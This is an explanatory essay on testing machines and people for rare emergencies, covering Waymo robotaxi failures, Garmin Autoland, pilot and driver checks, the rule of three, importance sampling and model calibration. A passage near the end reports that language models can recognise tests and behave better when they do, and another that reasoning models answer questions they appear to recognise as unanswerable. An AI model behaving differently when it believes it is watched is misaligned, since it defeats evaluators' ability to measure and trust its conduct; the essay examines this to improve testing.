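Waymo tracked a storm approaching San Francisco and reduced its fleet before pausing its robotaxi service at around 11 a.m. on 18 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One car still blocked a flooded intersection, and another broke down elsewhere. Barmann's *Monday Morning Headlines* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped all service in the city from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the next storms, with no date for its return. Keeping every car off the road prevents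 them from getting stuck, but it also leaves passengers without service during the emergency.

### The overall crash record

By Waymo's figures, the fleet that had these failures crashes far less often than human drivers do. According to Rivers, the company puts the reduction at 95% for serious crashes. In December 2025, it said its cars had twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). An earlier study of 56.7 million miles by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than expected from human drivers in the same areas.

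A car can only pass a stopped school bus illegally when it meets one, so the useful way to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers is by the share of stopped buses that each passes. By distance, Waymo's violations were rare. NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that its cars were covering about two million miles a week. The 12 citations that Waymo linked to its software fault fell within about seven weeks, or 14 million miles. That is about one per 1.2 million miles, which a person driving 12,000 miles a year would take a century to cover.

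Waymo maintains that its cars handle school buses better than people do, but Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* gives a "back-of-the-envelope" estimate that they commit perhaps ten times as many violations as human drivers. It does not show the calculation, and neither claim can be checked without knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met. Human drivers break this law too. Five other vehicles besides the Waymo illegally passed the bus in Austin on 12 January.

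Koopman's more general objection to relying on total mileage is that the safe miles before a new fault appeared were driven by different software. Waymo says the school-bus fault, for example, appeared only with its August 2025 software release. The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July, so almost none of that driving could have revealed the fault.

The cars seem to do better in emergencies that require a fast reaction. On 23 January 2026, a nine-year-old girl ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her. Waymo said the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). At that speed, it had less than an eighth of its original kinetic energy. Waymo estimated that an attentive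 human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Federal investigators are still examining the collision, including whether the car should have been going more slowly outside a school.

Waymo's cars could therefore prevent many injuries and still handle some rare situations worse than people do. A large enough reduction in ordinary crashes might justify accepting some rare failures, but only those the company cannot avoid. Austin's request concerned a few hours on school days, so Waymo could have granted it and kept the safety benefit of its cars the rest of the time.

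### An aircraft that landed itself

On the day of the San Francisco blackout, Garmin's Autoland successfully handled a real emergency in Colorado. The system is designed to land small aircraft when the pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. It selects an airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, broadcasts its plan over the radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The FAA first certified it in 2020.

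A twin-engined King Air was flying from Aspen to the Denver area with two pilots and no passengers when it lost cabin pressure, and Garmin's Autoland system started automatically. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and were able to fly, but left the system on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. Autoland landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first start-to-finish use in a real emergency.

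The landing shows that Autoland can complete its task outside a test, although two pilots were watching and could have taken over. Its automated radio message wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. This did no harm, because controllers would have cleared the runway anyway.

Autoland has a much narrower task than a driverless taxi. It responds the same way whether the pilot has fainted or the cabin has lost pressure, so, like the symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, it does not need to diagnose the cause. It has runway data in advance, and controllers keep other aircraft out of its way. It also needs an aircraft that still flies normally, so it could not have helped the crew of United flight 232, who had no working flight controls, or the crew of US Airways flight 1549, who had no thrust and no runway within reach.

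### Sorting the failures

| Situation | What went wrong | Result of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Dependence on people: the cars waited for confirmation | Cars no longer need to ask during a known regional outage |
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Choice of rule: clearing the way took priority over waiting | Incidents continued, and NHTSA is investigating why |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Dependence on people: the assistant gave a wrong answer | Still under NTSB investigation |
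| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | Recognition, choice of rule, or both | The correction did not generalise, and 11 more incidents followed |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Choice of response: the car slowed but did not stop | Restrictions reduce exposure, but two cars got into trouble in November |
| Police directions, 2026 | Probably memory: the officer was no longer in view | Too early to tell |

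The closed lanes are the only case in which the cars clearly could have failed to recognise the situation. The cars detected the problem in the blackout and the flood, and they usually slowed or stopped at the school buses before driving on. The driving models that Seyam and colleagues tested in simulation also detected most of the vehicles they hit. Better sensors would therefore have prevented few of these incidents.

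Two of the faults came from conflicts between sensible rules. A car should not block a bus, and it should avoid hazards on a freeway, but each rule sometimes overrode a more important one. Engineers can test every rule separately and still miss such a conflict, because it appears only when a situation triggers both rules at once, which is more likely in rare situations.

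## Testing readiness for events that almost never happen

Regulators have to decide whether a pilot or a driving system is ready for an emergency before the emergency happens. They test a limited number of situations and infer how the pilot or system would handle the others.

### What a licence check establishes

In a licence check, an examiner watches a candidate handle a few known events and grades the result. A pass is direct evidence about those events on that day, but much weaker evidence about other emergencies. If an examiner could draw three emergencies at random from all those a pilot might meet, a pilot able to handle 80% of the full set would still pass about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The examiner would need 14 emergencies to cut that pilot's chance of passing below 5%. Few checks are long enough for that many, so authorities also rely on the pilot's training, experience and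 earlier checks.

The British driving test shows how much luck a short test can involve. In Baughan and Sexton's *Driving Tests* (2001), 366 learners took the test twice within a few days, with no feedback in between. Only 64% got the same result both times, compared with the 52% expected by chance at those pass rates. Of the 137 who passed the first test, 57 failed the second.

Examiners sitting in the same car agree closely, so Baughan and Sexton attribute most of the inconsistency to learners who are barely good enough. If a learner makes serious errors at random, averaging *m* per test, and one such error means failure, the chance of passing is exp(−*m*). A learner with *m* = 0.5 passes 61% of the time, and two tests of that learner give the same result only 52% of the time. Lengthening the test or giving more weight to minor errors, which are more common, would make the results more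 consistent.

In records of almost 30,000 new drivers, those who had made more minor errors in the driving test reported more accidents in their first six months, once Baughan and Sexton adjusted for how much they drove and how often they drove in the dark. Without that adjustment, men who had made more errors reported no more accidents, and women only slightly more, but these drivers also drove less, and less often in the dark. Weak pilots cannot choose to avoid an engine failure the way weak drivers can choose not to drive at night.

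### How well examiners agree

Airline examiners agree less closely. Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues showed 28 instructors and evaluators from one airline a 25-minute film of a crew in a simulator (*As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*). In the film, an engine failed during take-off, and the crew had to abandon one landing and try another with limited fuel. The evaluators marked 29 actions as done or not done, and the researchers compared their marks with reference marks chosen by the people who wrote the criteria.

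The evaluators matched the reference on 80% of the marks, with individual scores from 52% to 97%. They marked 17% of completed actions as missing and 32% of missing actions as complete. The second error is more serious in a safety check, which is supposed to catch omissions. The crew's handling of the engine failure met the standard, but only 54% of the evaluators marked it correctly. Experienced evaluators did no better than new ones.

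The grading sheet was new and confused some of the evaluators, so they might have agreed more with practice. But they only had to watch a film, while an examiner in a real session also has to run the simulator.

Disagreement over grades remains even after discussion. In *Good reasons for high variability (low inter-rater reliability) in performance assessment*, Roth, Mavin and Munro (2014) asked nine pairs of pilots from one airline to grade a filmed captain. After an abandoned landing, the captain wanted to try again, but the first officer was worried about fuel and wanted to go to another airport. Each pair could replay the film and had to agree on its grades.

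The pairs' grades for the captain's knowledge covered the whole scale, from 1 to 5. One pair thought his plan broke the rules on fuel reserves, while another thought he knew the rules and had found a legitimate way to make the fuel last. Some pairs said the two pilots had discussed their options too late, one said too early, and two said both. Two of the nine pairs gave grades that would have made the captain repeat the assessment.

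Roth and colleagues argue that the pairs had good reasons for their grades and that airlines could discuss such differences in training. That is sensible for training, but a pilot's licence should not depend on who the examiner is. Emergencies may be easier to grade than routine flying. In a small preliminary study, Gontar and Hoermann (2015) found that raters agreed more about skills such as teamwork when the crew's workload was high.

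### Checks without a briefing

Announced checks have a further weakness, since Casner's 747 pilots struggled when familiar emergencies took unfamiliar forms. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017) describes an alternative scheme available to American airlines that replaces fixed hours with training and tests of proficiency. The scheme includes a partial remedy called First Look, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *14 CFR Ch. I* (2024) defines as an assessment of designated tasks before the session's briefing, training or practice on them. First Look helps airlines find skills that have declined since the last session.

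First Look removes the rehearsal, but pilots still arrive at a simulator on a scheduled day, expecting something to go wrong.

### The rule of three

Developers can test a machine many thousands of times, which makes it possible to put a number on what a clean record proves. Let *p* be the chance of failure in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

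(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is, with 95% confidence, no higher than about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations, for example, cannot rule out a risk of 3%.

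Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same argument about self-driving cars. At the time, American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The table gives the distance a test fleet would need to drive for 95% confidence. The middle row extends their method to a test with one death.

| What the test has to show | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
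|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', with no deaths in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The same, with one death in the test | 435 million | 20 years |
| Death rate to within 20%, if it is similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

A fleet of 100 cars now looks small. Waymo's cars were covering two million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, and 8.8 billion would take about 84 years. In a mailing-list discussion that December, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly", because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years.

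Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before regulators allow its cars on the road in large numbers. A large fleet's record comes too late for that decision. Aviation has the same problem in a more extreme form. A manufacturer would need three billion accident-free flight hours to show, from flight records alone, that an aircraft has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident per hour. A single aircraft flying continuously would take about 342,000 years to log them.

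The rule of three also assumes that the system and its use stay the same, but Waymo's cars changed when a software release introduced the school-bus fault.

### What was known beforehand

The rule uses only the clean record, but engineers also have evidence from design reviews, simulations and earlier models. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses Bayesian methods to combine the two kinds of evidence. These methods start from a prior level of confidence and update it as results arrive.

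Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car causes one death per billion miles, and think there is a 10% chance that it causes one per 10 million. After 30 million miles without a death, the chance that the car has the higher death rate falls from 10% to 0.6%. But if the higher rate is one death per 50 million miles, about twice the human rate, the chance falls only to 6%. If the engineers had started at 50% instead of 10%, it would still be 36%. Driving without a death can quickly rule out a very dangerous car, but to rule out a moderately dangerous one, the engineers have to rely largely on what they could justify believing before the test.

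The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider software that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their invented example, the software makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, two of them false alarms and two missed hazards, but the log records only the total. They show that assessors who try to use such a log cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Errors can also be hard to count, because if the car brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

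### Choosing the tests

Random driving wastes most of its miles on uneventful roads, so developers also test chosen scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show that neither method is always better at finding faults. An invented example with a budget of 100,000 tests illustrates their argument:

| | Fault in a rare situation | Fault in a common situation |
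|---|---|---|
| How much of driving the situation makes up | 1 in a million cases | 1 in 10 cases |
| How often the car fails in it | 1 time in 2 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Chance that 100,000 random tests find the fault | 5% | Almost 100% |
| Chance that 100 tests in each of 1,000 situations find it | Almost 100% | 10% |

The common fault would cause 200 times as many failures on the road. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years, so fixing many of them would barely improve reliability. But a failure count doesn't measure severity, and a rare failure that kills people may deserve more attention than a common one that dents a bumper.

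Scenario tests also do not give a failure rate by themselves. A car that passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios might fail every day or once a century, depending on how often the other ten occur.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes it possible to test mostly dangerous scenarios and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. It works as follows:

1. Engineers describe ordinary driving as a probability distribution *f*(*x*), where *x* is a scenario, including details such as speeds, distances and the moment a pedestrian steps out.
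2. They choose a second distribution, *g*(*x*), in which dangerous scenarios are much more common.
3. They draw *n* scenarios from *g* and run each in the simulator.
4. They give each failure the weight *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*), so a scenario that is 1,000 times more common in the tests than on the road counts as a thousandth of a failure.
5. They add up the weights and divide by *n*.

The over-representation in step 2 and the weights in step 4 cancel out, so the estimate is correct on average.

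Suppose the true chance of failure, *p*, is one in a million. In ordinary simulation, the typical relative error of the estimate after *n* runs is about 1/√(*np*), so engineers need to see about 100 failures to bring it down to 10%, which takes about 100 million runs. Now suppose they choose *g* so that a tenth of runs end in failure and every failure has a weight of 0.00001. The average is still one in a million (0.1 × 0.00001), but the relative error is now √(0.9/(0.1*n*)), or 3/√*n*, which reaches 10% after 900 runs.

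This saving depends on all the weights being equal, which is unrealistic. Suppose there is a second kind of failure, just as common on the road, that the engineers did not think of when they chose *g*. It turns up once in a million test runs, with a weight of 1. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but 900 runs will almost certainly miss the second kind and give an estimate of about one in a million, with an apparent error of 10%. If the second kind does turn up, the estimate jumps to more than one in a thousand. An estimate can therefore look precise when it is only half the true rate, and nothing in the test data would show the error.

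Weights also become more uneven as scenarios gain more variables. If 50 independent variables each multiply the weight by 1.2, together they multiply it by about 9,100. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses this problem by drawing scenarios from a mixture of simpler distributions.

The engineers also need to know how common each scenario is on real roads. If pedestrians step out three times as often as *f* assumes, the estimate for those crashes will be a third of what it should be, no matter how many runs the engineers do.

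### Accelerated testing of driving systems

In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues applied these ideas to a real automated car. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated vehicles to create dangerous situations around it, keeping only the moments that mattered for safety in the training data. The car then drove on highway and urban test tracks, reacting to the simulated traffic as if it were there. The method sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, which would reduce Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

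Later work has focused on whether such results can be trusted. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) points out that rare-event simulation commonly relies on simplified traffic models, which can make vehicle interactions less realistic. Its method searches directly through the paths vehicles could take and penalises those far from normal driving. This should produce more believable failures, but engineers still cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how often such paths occur.

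Zhao and colleagues propose comparing the simulator's failure rate with a rate measured on real roads. The two estimates can differ because of random error in the simulated sample, random error in the road sample, and bias in the simulator. Running more simulations reduces only the random error in the simulated sample.

In one invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points, but they reach only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and they pass only after improving the simulator. The check works for near misses because they are fairly common. It would not work for deaths, because 500 road scenarios would almost certainly include none, so even a simulator that could never produce a death would match the road results.

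### Events nobody thought to simulate

All these methods start from a description of what can happen. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it should work. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) explains that experts usually describe these conditions early in a project and often leave the description incomplete, because they cannot foresee how conditions such as weather and landing speed will combine. The paper proposes building the description from recorded data instead. Software can then compare new conditions with the recorded ones and raise an alarm when they differ too much.

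Such an alarm can work for an event that nobody imagined, but only if the event changes something the system measures. A description based on speed, altitude and weather would not register a police officer waving traffic through a red light. The alarm also does not determine how the system should respond.

In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often new kinds of events will occur. The estimate is the share of past events whose kind has appeared only once. If a fleet of cars has logged 10,000 unusual events and 300 of them are the only one of their kind, the method estimates that about 3% of the fleet's future unusual events will be of kinds not yet in the log. It doesn't measure how well the cars will handle those events.

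### When a system can recognise a test

The rule of three assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is not always true. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to apply their full pollution controls only then.

Researchers have found that language models can also often distinguish tests from ordinary use, without anyone programming them to, and that some behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 1% of real cases but never in a test it recognises, and it recognises 90% of tests. It would break the rule about once in 1,000 tests, so the testers would underestimate the real rate by a factor of ten.

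Pilots always know when they are in a simulator, so their checks have a similar weakness. But recognising a test does not give anyone a skill they lack. A pilot who recovers from a stall in a check has shown that he or she can recover from one, at least when expecting it, and the same is true of a model that solves a hard problem. Recognition matters more when the test measures a choice, such as whether to respect a restriction when nobody seems to be watching.

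Airlines supplement checks with recordings of ordinary flights, and developers can study how their models behave in ordinary use. Neither source contains many emergencies. Developers can make test emergencies harder to recognise as tests by building them from real records, but they need to measure how often the model still recognises them.

### What regulators accept as evidence

Aviation authorities cannot confirm a one-in-a-billion accident rate from flight hours alone, so they rely mainly on evidence about the design. Manufacturers analyse how each part could fail, show that no single failure would be catastrophic, and document how they wrote and tested the software. Such evidence is harder to produce for learned systems, because nobody writes their parameters by hand. Christensen and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies the concept of an operational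 design domain to any AI-based system, so developers have to state the conditions in which their system should work.

Salako and Muhammad summarise several standards that carmakers follow. ISO 26262 covers dangers from faulty electronics and software. It rates each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily they can control it, so a hazard that arises only in rare situations may get a lower rating and less rigorous treatment. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, as when Waymo's cars waited at dark traffic signals. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to AI, and UL 4600 sets out how to examine a company's whole argument that its vehicle is safe.

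The European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require approval before sale. Authorities audit the manufacturer's safety management and consider results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The rules give an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take 30 million hours without a death. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA relies heavily on crash reports, investigations and recalls once the vehicles are in use.

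Regulators can also allow a system into use in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small early fleet limits the harm from an undiscovered fault and each period of safe operation helps justify a larger fleet. The fleet has to grow gradually because a record without failures supports predictions only a short way ahead. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 that, with no other evidence, a system that has run for a given time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again.

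## Where the comparison between people and machines fails

Airlines, hospitals and regulators designed their drills, checklists and checks around human strengths and weaknesses. Machines have different ones, so a method that works for a crew may be unnecessary for a driving system, or may not address its main weakness.

### What a trainee already knows

A person who starts learning to drive at 17 has spent years walking, cycling and riding in cars. They already know that a child may follow a ball into the road, so lessons only have to cover what is specific to driving. *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need*, a guide from the British insurer Collingwood, cites the government's driving agency for the figure that learners need an average of 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice to be ready for the test.

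Driving systems have needed far more practice than human learners. Waymo's technical report *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) describes planning models trained on about 500,000 hours of driving, about the total for 7,500 learner drivers. This comparison makes learners look better than they are, because new drivers crash more often than experienced ones, but the gap is still very large.

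Simulation can replace most of the human examples. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy by self-play, which means that copies of the policy controlled every road user in the simulator and it learned by driving among them. They also penalised it for straying too far from the way people drive. They then tested it in nine-second scenes among recorded road users, who could not react to it, and counted the collisions it caused.

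| How the policy learned | Human driving used | Scenes with a collision the policy caused |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating people | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitating people | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a human example | 30 minutes | 0.7% |

The half-hour of human driving mainly taught the policy what other drivers expect. With it, the policy waited for others to pass instead of squeezing through narrow gaps. The policy still needed about 60 years of simulated driving to learn what a teenager learns in 67 hours.

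Pretraining, in which developers train a model on a huge general collection of text, images or video before adapting it to a job, gives a machine something closer to a trainee's background. Waymo says most simulators in its industry lack this background because they learn only from a company's own road data, whereas Waymo's simulator is built on a general video model. With pretraining, more of the learning happens at an earlier stage and can be shared by many later tasks. Because emergencies are rare, it matters how few examples the model needs after that. On some unfamiliar puzzle games, the best models now need fewer attempts than people do.

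People still do better than AI systems in physical and social situations. A driver who sees an unfamiliar arrangement of traffic cones knows that people may be working behind it. Waymo's cars, however, entered closed freeway lanes again after a correction meant to keep them out.

### No startle, and often no alarm

A machine has no startle reflex, so a bang cannot make it freeze for a few seconds. This is a clear advantage, but alarm also warns people of danger. The fire lieutenant knew only that something was wrong when he ordered his crew out of a burning house. A model can misread an unfamiliar scene and continue exactly as it would in a familiar one.

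Whether it does depends partly on calibration and abstention. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Abstention means declining to answer when the model doesn't know.

Leading models differ widely in how often they guess instead of abstaining when they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on many subjects. In October, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate of guessing at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. This newer model ranked second in factual knowledge, so knowing more has evidently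 not made OpenAI's models guess less.

The guessing rate affects how much a user can trust an answer. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58 of every 100 questions correctly. It answers about five of the other 42 wrongly, a guessing rate of 11%, and declines the rest, so about 7% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with as many correct answers but a guessing rate of 59% would give about 25 wrong answers, or 30% of all the answers it gave.

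These are questions of fact, with no picture to interpret and no deadline. Detecting AI-generated portraits is a little closer to judging a scene. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident. The worst, Llama 4 Maverick, had an average confidence of 87.5% and an accuracy of 58.3%. The best models in July were nearly calibrated, and GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. People's confidence was only a modest guide to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38.

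A model that is well calibrated on familiar material may not be well calibrated in an emergency. Yax and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten language models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. In other subjects it followed their consistency, meaning how strongly they favoured one answer over the others. A model that would make the same mistake every time therefore reports high confidence, which is the worst case for an operator who relies on it to signal when it needs help.

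Models also seem to know little about their particular weaknesses. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared 20 leading models on six benchmarks and found that their confidence largely followed a shared sense of which questions are hard. The models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they expressed doubt. A pilot with the same limitation would know that crosswind landings are difficult, but not that he or she is unusually bad at them.

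A model may also detect a problem without acting on it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often showed signs of recognising, while reasoning, that a question had no answer, but gave one anyway. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Newer models have replaced those in both studies, but the November guessing rates suggest that some developers have not solved the problem.

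Abstaining is safe only if someone else can take over or no action is needed. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an aircraft's control system has to keep flying the plane even when its confidence is low. A car that stops to request help may have to wait, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout. A machine is better protected against shock, while a person is probably still more likely to sense that something is wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The portrait results suggest that the person's advantage is shrinking.

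### Billions of miles, or a few hours

In February 2026, Waymo said its driving system had covered billions of miles in simulation, compared with nearly 200 million on real roads. At an average of 25 mph, a billion miles takes 40 million hours. A pilot who practices emergencies for eight hours a year gets 160 hours of practice in twenty years, so it would take 250,000 such pilots to reach 40 million hours. Most of the simulated miles presumably don't involve emergencies, but even a small share of them would be more practice than any person could get in a career.

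More practice brings smaller and smaller gains. The *Scaling Laws* report found that the performance of Waymo's planning models improves as a power law of the computing used to train them. If *C* is the amount of computing and *E* is the average error,

*E* = *aC*⁻ᵇ

where *a* and *b* are constants. Halving the error requires 2^(1/*b*) times as much computing. If *b* were 0.1 (an invented value), that would be 1,024 times as much. The law also describes average error, which rare events hardly affect.

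People learn more than machines from each practice run. After only 14 runs, most pilots in the Dutch experiment's varied group could handle a combination of faults they had never seen. Machines can do many more runs, which helps especially with emergencies that a simulator reproduces well. For other emergencies, a machine that practises a billion times can learn the simulator's mistakes.

### Copied skills and copied errors

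Every car in a fleet can receive a correction in the same week, whereas an airline has to train its pilots one by one. But the cars also share any fault that remains, so many can fail at once for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and an average failure rate does not show the risk of it.

Suppose a city has 1,000 driverless cars, and that in any citywide emergency each car has a 1% chance of getting stuck. The city's crews can clear 20 cars quickly. The table compares three fleets that all have this 1% average rate. In the middle fleet, there is a 0.5% chance that a shared fault stops every car, and otherwise each car has about a 0.5% chance of getting stuck on its own.

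| How the failures are related | Average cars stuck | Chance that no car gets stuck | Chance that more than 20 get stuck | Average number the crews cannot clear quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 0.004% | 0.15% | 0.003 |
| Half of them shared | 10 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 4.9 |
| All shared | 10 | 99% | 1% | 9.8 |

The crews can nearly always cope with independent failures. If the fault is fully shared, they have nothing to do in 99 emergencies out of 100 and face 1,000 stuck cars in the other one. A shared fault is also harder to find in advance. Over 50 emergencies, a fleet with independent failures would produce about 500 stuck cars for engineers to study, while a fleet with the shared fault would have a 61% chance of producing none.

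Shared faults also weaken backups. If three computers each fail 1% of the time and the majority decides, two must fail together to cause a wrong decision. When failures are independent, the chance of that is

3(0.01)²(0.99) + (0.01)³ ≈ 0.0003

or about one in 3,400. If a tenth of each computer's failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance rises to about one in 800, and the shared cause accounts for four-fifths of the wrong decisions. If the three computers are identical copies that always fail together, the chance is one in 100, as it would be with a single computer.

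Copies of a language model have much the same problem. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies of one model traded on the answers to 50 questions. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two copies, *N* copies are worth about

*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. The correlation averaged 0.68, so the ten copies were worth about 1.4. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone. All ten were right together or wrong together much more often than independent forecasters would be.

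Buying models from different companies may help less than expected. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But part of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could have predicted makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

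*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can also seem to share faults just because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models each get 90% of easy questions right and 10% of hard ones, and a test has equal numbers of both. Each model scores 50%, so a calculation from those scores alone predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on half the questions. The actual figure is 82%, even though the models share nothing except the questions. These studies therefore support the claim that extra models add less protection than their number implies, but they are weaker evidence of how much the models have in common.

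People share errors too. A generation of airline pilots learned to hold altitude in a stall because their airlines all taught the same exercise. But pilots also have different backgrounds and habits, and in Schroeder's study, those surprised by a stall made a variety of mistakes. Copying a system therefore gives machines an advantage over people when engineers know the fault and have a good correction, but a disadvantage when nobody has found the fault yet.

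Operators can limit the damage by updating a few vehicles at a time and keeping some on an older version, though this also delays good corrections. Competition may discourage variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which a shared method looks best to each organisation that adopts it, but can leave society worse off than varied, less accurate judgements would. A city whose taxi companies all bought the best driving software could have fewer crashes on most days but cope worse with a blackout.

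### Running the same emergency again

After an accident, investigators want to know whether a single change, such as a louder warning or a simpler procedure, would have prevented it. They can never be certain how a person would have responded to the change, because a person can face the same emergency for the first time only once. In Landman's stall experiment, the researchers had to give half the pilots the surprise stall first and the other half the expected one first, because the first stall could affect how a pilot handled the second.

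Researchers usually compare groups of people instead, which takes many participants. Suppose a new warning raises the share of pilots who respond correctly from 60% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual significance level, a study needs about 80 pilots in each group. Most of the simulator studies had 20 to 45 pilots in total.

Engineers can restore a machine to the state it was in just before the emergency, change one detail and run it again. They can also hold chance events constant, such as the random noise in a simulated sensor. If the result varies with a standard deviation of σ, and ρ is the correlation between the paired runs, the variance of the difference between them is

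2σ²(1 − ρ)

ρ is zero when the runs are unrelated. If using the same chance events raises ρ to 0.9, the variance falls to a tenth, and engineers need a tenth as many runs for the same precision.

Replay works well only if the simulation stays close to what happened. Waymo says that simulators that only reconstruct a recorded drive produce flawed images when the car takes a very different route, because its sensors never recorded that view. Waymo's generated simulations fill in the missing parts, but the further the car departs from the recording, the more the result depends on generated detail. Replay also needs complete records, and an AI agent that has changed a company's live database may have erased the data engineers need to recreate the situation.

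People can explain what they were thinking, which helps investigators understand how they misread the situation, though their accounts are not always accurate. The ability to replay an event is still one of the clearest advantages of machines.

### Working it out during the event

The crew of United flight 232 learned to steer with the throttles during the emergency. Most deployed models cannot learn this way, because their parameters stay fixed during use. But a model's output depends on its whole input, which can include everything it has observed and worked out since the event began. It can therefore try an action, record the result, form a theory about how the system works and use that theory in its next step. Researchers call this reasoning in context.

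*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this ability that uses original puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has a few keys, but no instructions or stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. In March 2026, people could solve every game, while leading AI systems scored below 1%.

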